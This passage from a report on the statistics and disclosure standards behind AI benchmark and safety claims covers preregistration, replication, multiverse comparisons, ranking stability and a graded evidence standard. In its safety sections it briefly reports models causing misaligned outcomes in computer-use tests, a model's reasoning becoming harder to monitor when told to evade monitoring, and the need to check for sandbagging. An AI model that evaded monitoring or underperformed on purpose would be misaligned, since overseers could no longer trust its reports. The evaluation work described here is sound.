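Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The fall doesn't seem to be due to the many earlier trials that measured things like weight or blood pressure, which are easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. By a rough count of the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, about half of the earlier trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones. A more serious weakness is that 18 of the 25 registered trials had started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Those researchers committed themselves before publishing, but they can't have registered there before starting.

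The evidence from psychology is mixed on whether preregistered studies have fewer positive results than other studies. *Preregistration in practice* describes two earlier comparisons in which they did (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but its own comparison found no such difference. Both earlier comparisons included registered reports, a stricter format, which may account for some of the gap.

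An AI developer could register the benchmarks, harness, prompts and budget it will use, and the rival models it will include, then publish every result. It could still build the model however it liked. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that committing to a type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive when the aim is good predictions.

Templates for preregistering AI evaluations already exist. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) asks evaluators to register their goals and plan, then explain any departures from the plan. Vaccaro's template, for behavioural experiments on AI agents, also has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. But few people seem to preregister benchmark evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public records on 635 benchmarks, and the preregistration link field was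 empty for all of them, though its sources may have missed some preregistrations.

Some AI researchers have preregistered other kinds of study, including the laboratory trial with novices, but the value of a registration depends on when it was written. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) discloses that its researchers registered one analysis a day after computing the result, in a document that claimed the registration came first. They have since withdrawn that document. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) has a freeze time recorded to the second, but only in the team's private files. Readers can check that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but they have to trust the team about when it was written.

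Even an independent timestamp can't show that nobody saw the results before registration. Heart trials take years, but a developer can run a benchmark privately, keep the settings that worked, and register them the next day. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers commit to a procedure and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

They tested this on research that uses language models to label data, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories, when the second day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the first task and 72.7% for the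 second. In the preregistered part of the study, six of the seven set-ups that had produced false findings on the previous model did not do so on the new one, Grok 4.20.

Chance alone could produce a figure like 72.7%. A false finding on the food task meant choosing the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would do that about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its false findings would disappear on the next attempt. This doesn't count against the method, which is supposed to remove lucky results too.

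An independent tester could apply the same idea to benchmarks by publishing the prompts, graders and budget before the next models come out. It wouldn't work as well for developers, who can test their own next model long before the public knows about it.

### Registered reports

A preregistered study with a disappointing result may still go unpublished. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish whatever they find.

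*Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which could explain some of the difference. But 96% isn't a believable success rate for all the studies that psychologists ran, since nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study large enough to confirm it. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and found no difference in novelty.

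In the AI counterpart, someone other than the developer would promise, before running the test, to publish the score. Arena's rule for public models comes close, since it requires Arena to finish any test it starts and publish the score. No major developer appears to have submitted a launch evaluation to reviewers in this way. Journals can impose conditions on researchers because researchers need publications, but a company can publish a launch post without anyone's permission.

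Peer review is also slow compared with how quickly benchmarks become outdated. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew its recommendation in July, so reviewers might have approved a plan to use it just as it became useless. It would be more practical for them to approve a general procedure for testing each new model, including how to replace outdated tasks.

### Independent replication

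Vaccaro adds that economics projects similar to the 2015 one also found that many results failed to replicate and that effects shrank, even though the replications were designed to have a good chance of detecting the effects. In a multi-laboratory replication, several teams repeat one study with the same plan, which helps distinguish a false finding from one that depends on a particular laboratory.

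A benchmark result is replicated when another organisation tests the same model on the same tasks, which is rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark had scores from only one party. They could compare scores from different organisations on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't allow for random variation, so some of these differences may be noise. Others may come from different settings, but readers usually can't check, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

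Governments are trying to make outside testing more common. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI testers, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which advises outside organisations on running existing automated tests.

Psychologists who repeat a study can usually recruit people much like the original participants, but AI testers may find that the original model is gone. When Epoch AI tested o3 on FrontierMath, the released model was different from the one OpenAI had announced. Vaccaro warns that a provider may also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so researchers should record the exact version and the date they used it. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that models accessed through shared online services failed a preregistered reliability test. Open-weight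 models are easier to study because anyone can keep a copy. With closed models, the developer decides who gets access before release and when to withdraw the model.

### Twelve comparisons of the same two models

A *multiverse analysis* runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports all the results. This shows how much the conclusion depends on which version is chosen, though it doesn't show which version is right.

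Vaccaro studied anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, by running 2,430 versions of an experiment. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the question and other details, and their results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher who published only one version could have reported anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

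Vaccaro thinks ordinary benchmarks carry less of this risk because their questions and scoring rules are fixed. This is fair for a multiple-choice test, but researchers running an agentic benchmark can choose the harness, prompts and token budget, and those running a benchmark with an AI judge can choose the judge.

Suppose a tester compares models A and B on 500 programming tasks. Three prompts seem reasonable, as do two token budgets and two graders, one that runs tests and one that is an AI reviewer. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 comparisons. The table gives A's lead over B in percentage points, so a negative number means that B is ahead:

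| Budget and grader | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget, tests | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| Small budget, AI reviewer | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Large budget, tests | +4 | +3 | +5 |
| Large budget, AI reviewer | +2 | +1 | +3 |

From these 12 comparisons, A's developer could truthfully publish a five-point lead for A, and B's developer a four-point lead for B. A fair report would print the whole table and say that A led in seven of the 12, by a median of one point, with results ranging from four points behind to five ahead. It would add that A led in all six comparisons with the large budget, while B led in five of the six with the small one.

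Seven wins out of 12 aren't enough for the report to call A the better model. Twelve coin tosses produce at least seven heads 39% of the time, and these comparisons provide even less evidence than 12 independent tosses because they share the same models and tasks. If each lead has a standard error of 1.8 points, as in the earlier example with a typical correlation, only the leads of four or five points are significant by themselves. The count also depends on which versions of the test are included. Adding a third, even smaller budget at which B always led would reduce A's record to seven out of 18. Testers should choose the versions before they see the results and leave out any they couldn't defend, such as one with a grader known to reject correct work.

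The pattern across budgets is more useful to a buyer than the count, but the tester noticed it only after looking at the table. The tester should next register it as a hypothesis and test it on new tasks.

Psychologists can usually reanalyse existing data for almost nothing, but each prompt and budget here needs a new run. Both graders can score the same answers, so the tester needs six runs of each model, or 6,000 attempts. These would cost about $7,700 at $1.29 per task, the cost of the top model on Vals AI's leaderboard. A large developer could easily afford this, but a university group might have to use fewer tasks.

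Researchers have begun to vary test conditions in this way. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the AI judge used for ArenaHard. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models on safety under different evaluation conditions. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest, but a model trained for finance moved across nine places. The models in the middle of the ranking, which a buyer would most need help telling apart, moved most.

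### The ImageNet replication

Machine learning had its own large replication project. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. They worried that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images, and that some of the apparent progress was therefore not real.

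To build a new test set for ImageNet, researchers collected pictures from Flickr, the original source, and from a similar period, then paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the 10,000 new images, and chance could account for only about one point either way. On CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

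The order of the models barely changed. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet test and 44.0% on the new one, but ranked 64th on both. The top model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and finished third, while the fourth-placed model moved up to first. The old first and fourth models had been 0.4 points apart, and their new scores were equal to one decimal place.

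Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The multiplier was above 1, so each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one, and better models lost less accuracy. If tuning to the old images had caused most of the drop, the latest models should have lost the most, because they had been through the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest new images, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy. Small differences in how people selected the images had therefore changed the scores by more than ten points, even though the team tried to copy the original method.

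In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but meant to be as different from it as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and found that the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Each design also improved on earlier ones by a similar amount.

### Rankings of language models

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, who studied how models rank on ImageNot with Salaudeen, concludes from these results that benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models. Accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings do so surprisingly well. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers made real progress despite ignoring the statistical advice to lock test sets away.

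Hardt doesn't think this stability automatically extends to language models. The ImageNet-era designs were all trained on the same images, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each language model was trained for a given test, so a weaker model may score higher because it had more of that training. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this that needs no separate training data. Model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, differed from each other under ordinary testing but agreed much more closely after every model had been trained on the task. This method shows which model is best after such training, which is useful to a company that plans to train its own version but less so to one that will use the model as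 it comes. Outsiders also usually can't retrain a commercial model.

Many rankings also combine results from several tasks. If they do this by averaging ranks, adding new models can reverse the order of two existing ones, a problem familiar from voting. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two weak models then join. They come last on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model has changed. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this, but would give the most weight to tasks with the widest spread of scores.

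A third difficulty is that people are running out of ways to judge the best models. Hardt notes that AI judges are biased in their own favour. When a new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

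Tests on language models mostly support trusting large differences in rank but not small ones. The leading models did about as well on GSM1k as on the original maths problems. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on reworded versions of three benchmarks. Rankings stayed stable on MMLU, which covers many subjects, but changed noticeably more on SQuAD, a reading test, and AMEGA, a medical benchmark.

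*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models using only questions that didn't seem to favour any one model family, while keeping the same mix of topics and difficulty. The old and new rankings had correlations between 0.90 and 0.95, so only about 3% to 5% of all pairs of models changed order. But among pairs from different families that started within one point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the five benchmarks. That was at least 17 percentage points more than when the researchers chose comparable questions at random, so chance alone doesn't explain the changes.

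Nearly equal scores can also hide large differences between models. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials test, which had become too easy to separate them, but were 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat* (2026), a new benchmark of materials research. GPT-6 Astra came first on *FrontierMat* in 97% of 10,000 resamplings of the problems. This shows that its lead didn't depend on a few questions, but it might not lead on a different kind of materials test.

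Hardt's rule is therefore still useful for language models when the gap is clear, the new task is similar and the models have been equally prepared. The evidence is weaker when a ranking must hold on a different task, as in Gevers and Daelemans's study of common sense.

Even a perfectly reliable ranking of models is not enough for some decisions. It can help a clinic choose between two chatbots, but the better one may still make too many mistakes to use. The lowest-ranked model may also be capable enough to be dangerous. Both judgments depend on absolute scores, which fell by more than ten points on ImageNet when researchers carefully tried to recreate the test.

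## Standards of evidence for each kind of claim

A clinic that wants to know whether a chatbot makes too many mistakes must decide how much testing is enough. Researchers and public bodies have published several standards that could help. Most list what testers should do and disclose, and nearly all are voluntary.

### What the existing standards require

For coding leaderboards, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would have to say how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what they did to limit leakage and how much uncertainty remains. They would also have to report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The rule would cover companies' private benchmarks too. OpenAI did not publish such a trail when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified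 and SWE-Bench Pro. It reported how many tasks were faulty but not its verdict on each one, so other testers could not recalculate their scores without the faulty tasks.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader draft, AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers supported its advice to qualify claims and to release transcripts, the full records of what a model did. They objected that the draft concentrates on how often a model succeeds and gives too little attention to how reliably it does so. In more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

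The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft. The Network wants testers to use the same graders and scoring rules for every model, but it allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Testers who adjust a prompt should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the score. They should also compare an automated grader's results with human judgements on a representative sample.

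Two other standards cover particular kinds of test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) covers chemical and biological tests, where developers' reports often leave outsiders unable to judge the quality of the testing. It gives developers 28 reporting criteria in six categories, with examples of exemplary reporting. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for people who build tests of agents. They should check that a model needs the intended ability to solve each task, and that it passes only if it has solved the task. The International Network refers testers of agents to this checklist.

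NIST is also working on studies of *uplift*, which measure how much a system improves what people can do. It is taking comments until 22 February on a draft it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for superintelligence.

According to the International Network, the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that the result should not come from a flaw in the test, that it should hold under real conditions, and that other testers should be able to reproduce it. Anthropic says that its compliance framework covers the code. But the requirement applies to assessments of serious risks, so it is unlikely to affect a coding score in a launch post.

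Developers lose little by ignoring the voluntary standards, and a developer that follows them when others don't may lose press coverage to less careful rivals. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model, so large customers could give developers a reason to follow the standards by refusing to consider scores without an audit trail. Leaderboard operators could also refuse to list those scores.

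### A graded standard

Better disclosure does not determine what a developer may fairly say about the results, and the International Network's guidance explicitly excludes interpretation. The following table is this report's own synthesis, and no organisation has adopted it.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would defeat it | Wording the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | The exact model, benchmark version, tasks, harness, budget and number of runs, plus a check of some passes and failures | Grading errors or illegitimate passes that would noticeably change the score, or undisclosed omissions | "Model A passed 70% of these 500 tasks in this harness." |
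| **Comparison** | The same tasks and grader for both models, matched settings or equal tuning effort, and an interval for the difference that covers the choice of tasks | An interval that includes zero, a different winner under another reasonable setting, or one model's prior exposure to the tasks | "A does better than B on this kind of task under these settings." |
| **Ability** | A definition of the ability, tasks that cover it, fresh examples, and agreement with an independent test of the same ability | A large drop on fresh or reworded tasks, or conflicting results from other tests of the ability | "A can usually do these kinds of task." |
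| **Performance in use** | A trial on the user's own kind of work, compared with the current way of doing it, that counts checking time and serious failures | No benefit after checking, or rare failures that cost more than the model saves | "In this team, A cut the time for this work by about a fifth." |
| **Absence** | Strong elicitation without refusals, budgets beyond what an attacker is likely to have, enough failures to limit the plausible success rate, and checks for sandbagging | A legitimate success, a score that still rises with the budget, or tasks that reject correct work | "Testers did not find this ability with these methods and this budget." |

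To rule out selective reporting, a developer that makes an ability or comparison claim should also publish every result from a preregistered testing plan.

How much money and time it takes to test to this standard depends on the claim. A developer already knows most of what it must disclose for a score claim. Checking the grades takes longer. The engineers who corrected SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours on 731 tasks, and at that rate a check of 100 tasks would take about 55 hours. A workplace trial can take months, and a newer model may be out by then. A company in a hurry can publish its score on launch day and wait for better evidence before saying that the model will save customers time.

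Long tasks are harder to afford. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 large engineering and research projects, the strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours on a task. Five runs of each project could take one model up to 3,400 hours. Running them in parallel would take less time but wouldn't lower the cost. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice. A university group could reasonably run fewer tasks, as long as it published the wider interval and made a weaker claim.

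For performance in use, a buyer also needs to know how the failures are distributed. Suppose two models each complete 70% of a team's tasks. If one always fails the same 30%, the team can give those tasks to a person, but if the other fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything it does. The Princeton researchers recommend running each task several times to tell these cases apart, and reporting the worst failures as well as the average. They add that a model with 90% accuracy might be suitable as an assistant but not for work that nobody checks, so anyone making a claim about use should specify which of the two they mean.

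#### Tests that outsiders cannot see

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but makes its faults harder to find. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a voluntary programme, AITE, that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. If a public body keeps the questions secret, developers can't tune their models to them, but readers still have to trust the people who wrote the questions and graded the answers.

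A reasonable compromise would be to let an outside auditor confidentially inspect the tasks and a sample of the graded answers. The test's owner could publish the auditor's count of faulty tasks immediately and the tasks themselves after retiring the test. Until an outsider has inspected a test, its scores should support only a score claim that names the owner. For example, OpenAI could write that its new model solved 63.9% of OpenAI's private database tasks, but it should not use that figure to claim that the model is better than its rivals at database work.

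#### Following the checklist without improving the test

A developer can satisfy a checklist and still mislead. A rule that every score needs a standard error, for example, doesn't settle which uncertainty the error must cover. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, is 55.8%, with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The model made 15 attempts at each of 66 tasks. The simple formula gives 1.6 points if all 990 attempts count as separate tasks:

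√(0.558 × 0.442 / 990) = 1.6 points

The published error therefore seems to leave out most of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If the model always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the error for a wider population of similar tasks would be about six points. The true error probably lies between the published figure and six points. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead. For a companion benchmark of scientific work, it reports errors about twice as large and explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks.

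Readers could have calculated the wider error themselves from the results for each task, so publishing those results is a better safeguard than adding another item to the checklist. Transcripts would also let readers look for illegitimate passes. But published transcripts can leak a test's answers, so a developer may need to give them to an auditor and publish only the table of passes and failures.

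### Comparing models on safety

A claim that one model is safer than another needs more than the evidence for an ordinary comparison. The developer should state:

- which harm the test concerns, and how bad each kind of failure would be;
- whether it compared bare models or finished products with their usual safeguards, and whether the harness, tools, permissions and budget matched;
- how much effort went into getting each model to misbehave, including expert hours, attempts, token limits and any chance to adapt the attacks;
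- how it chose the test cases, and whether it used one of the models to find them;
- how capable each model is;
- how often the models seemed to recognise the test.

Two results in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, show why test settings matter. The post reports how often models caused unintended harm in OpenAI's own computer-use tests. For what it calls a fair comparison, OpenAI ran each model in a simple harness without the protections it normally adds for customers. It also tested its own two models with Auto-review, a system that checks an agent's actions.

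| Model | Misaligned outcomes in the simple harness | With OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about nine times GPT-6 Astra's without Auto-review, and less than two and a half times with it. The first comparison is more useful to researchers studying the models, and the second to customers choosing between OpenAI's products. Neither shows how Anthropic's products compare with OpenAI's, because the tests left out most of the protections around them. OpenAI says it selected the tasks adversarially but doesn't say which model it used to select them. If it looked for tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed, that model would look worse than on a neutral selection.

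The evidence supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of misaligned outcomes among the models OpenAI tested, on OpenAI's tasks and in its simple harness, but not the launch post's claim that it is the world's most aligned model. The post also reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. A customer who relies on monitoring might reasonably care more about that than about the lower rate of misaligned outcomes.

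A low turn limit can also distort a safety comparison. OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit 20 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, which makes the new model look about seven times as capable. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that a limit of 300 turns had held GPT-5.6 Sol back. It scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which makes the new model look about three and a half times as capable. Someone deciding whether GPT-5.6 Sol had needed stronger safeguards should use the higher figure, because paying customers would not have faced that limit.

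### Three coding scores from September 2026

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI released new models in the first week of September 2026. All three reported results on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. The table draws on Meta's *Muse Spark* page, OpenAI's post, Anthropic's system card and two outside accounts of Meta's methods and release.

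| | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 score | 75.4% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Whichever level scored highest | Maximum |
| Source of rivals' coding scores | Public leaderboard for DeepSWE | Not stated for DeepSWE | Developers' reports and public leaderboards |
| Could customers use the tested version? | Not at launch | A few at launch, others within days | Yes |

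Anthropic averaged five runs, while OpenAI doesn't say how many runs its coding scores come from. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) points out that scores like these don't come from one controlled experiment, even though they look like leaderboard rankings. Marie considers it fine to quote a rival's published score if the test conditions were the same.

Scores for the same model on a benchmark of the same name can vary widely between launch tables. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%. Marie thinks gaps this large probably come from differences in the benchmark version, tools, budget or scoring.

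The 1.3-point gap between Muse Spark and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE is fewer than two tasks. With a single run of each model, the standard error of the difference would be about four points, so there is no good reason to rank either one first. Muse Spark's eight-point lead over Fable 5.1 is about two standard errors, which is moderate evidence that Fable 5.1 did worse on this test. The evidence would be stronger if Meta had also averaged several runs.

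One possible explanation for Anthropic's low score is that the hidden tests rejected some valid solutions, including some more thorough than the task required, which Anthropic found when it read records of failed runs. This is plausible, since other coding benchmarks have had the same fault. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the failures this explains, and the same tests may have rejected valid work by the other models. A reviewer should check the failed runs of all three models in the same way before anyone corrects the ranking.

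OpenAI's post also says that GPT-6 Astra "is the best model for software engineering to date". GPT-6 Astra leads in three of the six rows in the post's coding table. It trails by less than half a point on both versions of FrontierCode, a test of whether a patch is ready to merge, and by 1.1 points on Artificial Analysis's coding index.

GPT-6 Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is doubtful. It scored 57.9%, 2.1 points above Fable 5.1, but the benchmark's public leaderboard and Anthropic list scores 2.5 points apart for the older Claude Fable 5, even though both were obtained in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. Anthropic also reports 60.9% for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, available to a limited group of approved users. OpenAI's table uses Mythos scores for Claude on two other tests but Fable 5.1's lower score here. That is a fair choice for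 ordinary customers, who can't use Mythos, but a claim about the best model should mention the Mythos score.

The prompts also differed. On FrontierCode, which fails patches that change files outside the task, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it did not optimise this instruction for the benchmark and normally gives the model similar instructions in Codex. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced changes outside the task, but it reported the model's scores without that instruction. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 0.9 points on the larger version of the test, and the different instructions could easily account for that lead.

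The strongest sentence that the evidence supports is therefore:

> In September 2026, each developer tested its own model on DeepSWE v1.1. Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored about the same, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower. The test settings were not shown to match, and the scores do not establish which model is best at coding.

An article about Muse Spark should say that customers couldn't yet use the version Meta tested. The launch post for GPT-6 Astra quotes companies that liked the model, including one that said its code needed less revision. Such reports can help a buyer decide what to try, but they are weak evidence for claims about how well the model performs in use, because OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

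A better comparison need not be expensive. An independent tester could run all three models five times on the 113 tasks, for a total of 1,695 attempts. Cursor found that GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort cost $5.69 per task on a different coding benchmark. At that price, the comparison would cost about $9,600. It would still cover only DeepSWE tasks, so a claim about ability would also need results from other benchmarks.

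### Testers who depend on developers

No outside tester could have run that comparison in the week of the launches, because Meta was holding back the maximum-reasoning version for more safety testing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. Artificial Analysis tested the version customers could use and gave it 61 on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below Fable 5.1's 66. That index covers much more than coding, so the result doesn't contradict Meta's DeepSWE score. The DeepSWE score was also missing from the benchmark's public leaderboard as of 4 September, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026).

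Before a release, outside testers depend on the developer even more, because it can choose whom to invite, how long they have and which version they see. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself and brought in outside evaluators for some of the risk assessments. A developer that can stop inviting testers who find bad results may not need to suppress those results.

Access agreements could make testers less dependent on developers. They should specify the model version, the testing time and the available settings. They should also let testers publish without the developer's approval, with a narrow exception for dangerous technical details. Testers should disclose who paid them and what they requested but didn't get. A developer should call a test independent only if the testers controlled the method and could publish an unfavourable result. By this standard,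 METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was outside testing but not fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the published summary.

Some details of evaluations are too sensitive to publish. Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with selected organisations such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). An institute could then publish its own judgement of whether the testing supports the developer's conclusion. The public would still have to trust the institute, but the institute has less reason than the developer to want the model to look safe.

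A test run independently of the developer can still be a poor test. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how anyone can create meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models. Independent testers therefore need to publish their methods and raw results too.

### Why a warning needs less evidence than a reassurance

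A strict standard could hide real dangers if it kept developers from reporting anything they hadn't proved. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals could run online influence campaigns. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test seemed too easy to separate strong models, and its targets were simulated people, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive. It is too weak to show that the model can manipulate real people. Reporting it was still better than leaving it out, because otherwise other researchers would not have known that the question needed a better test.

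The same evidence can justify a warning and fail to justify a reassurance because the two mistakes have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, L the harm it would then cause without extra safeguards, and C the cost of safeguards that would prevent that harm. The safeguards are worth having if

p · L > C, so p > C / L

If a harm would be 100 times as bad as the burden of the safeguards against it, the safeguards are worth having whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. A tester who puts that probability at 5% should warn the developer, even though the model is probably harmless. To tell the developer that it doesn't need the safeguards, the tester would need enough evidence to bring the probability below 1%. That is much harder, especially because a model that fails a hundred attempts could still have a success rate of about 3%.

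Anthropic follows this reasoning in parts of its system card, making decisions that did not require proof that the model was dangerous. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher threshold for biological weapons, but was uncertain enough to keep the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 that it had used for Fable 5. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

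Warnings also have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards will block some harmless work. A warning can also be good publicity, because a company that calls its model dangerous is telling customers that the model is powerful. A warning should therefore include the evidence, the tester's confidence and what would change the assessment. If testers later find that an illegitimate pass or a faulty task led to the warning, they should withdraw the warning as publicly as they made it.

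A more costly response should also require stronger evidence. In the example, a 5% chance of danger justifies the safeguards. A permanent ban on the model might cost 50 times as much, and by the same formula would require a chance of danger above 50%.
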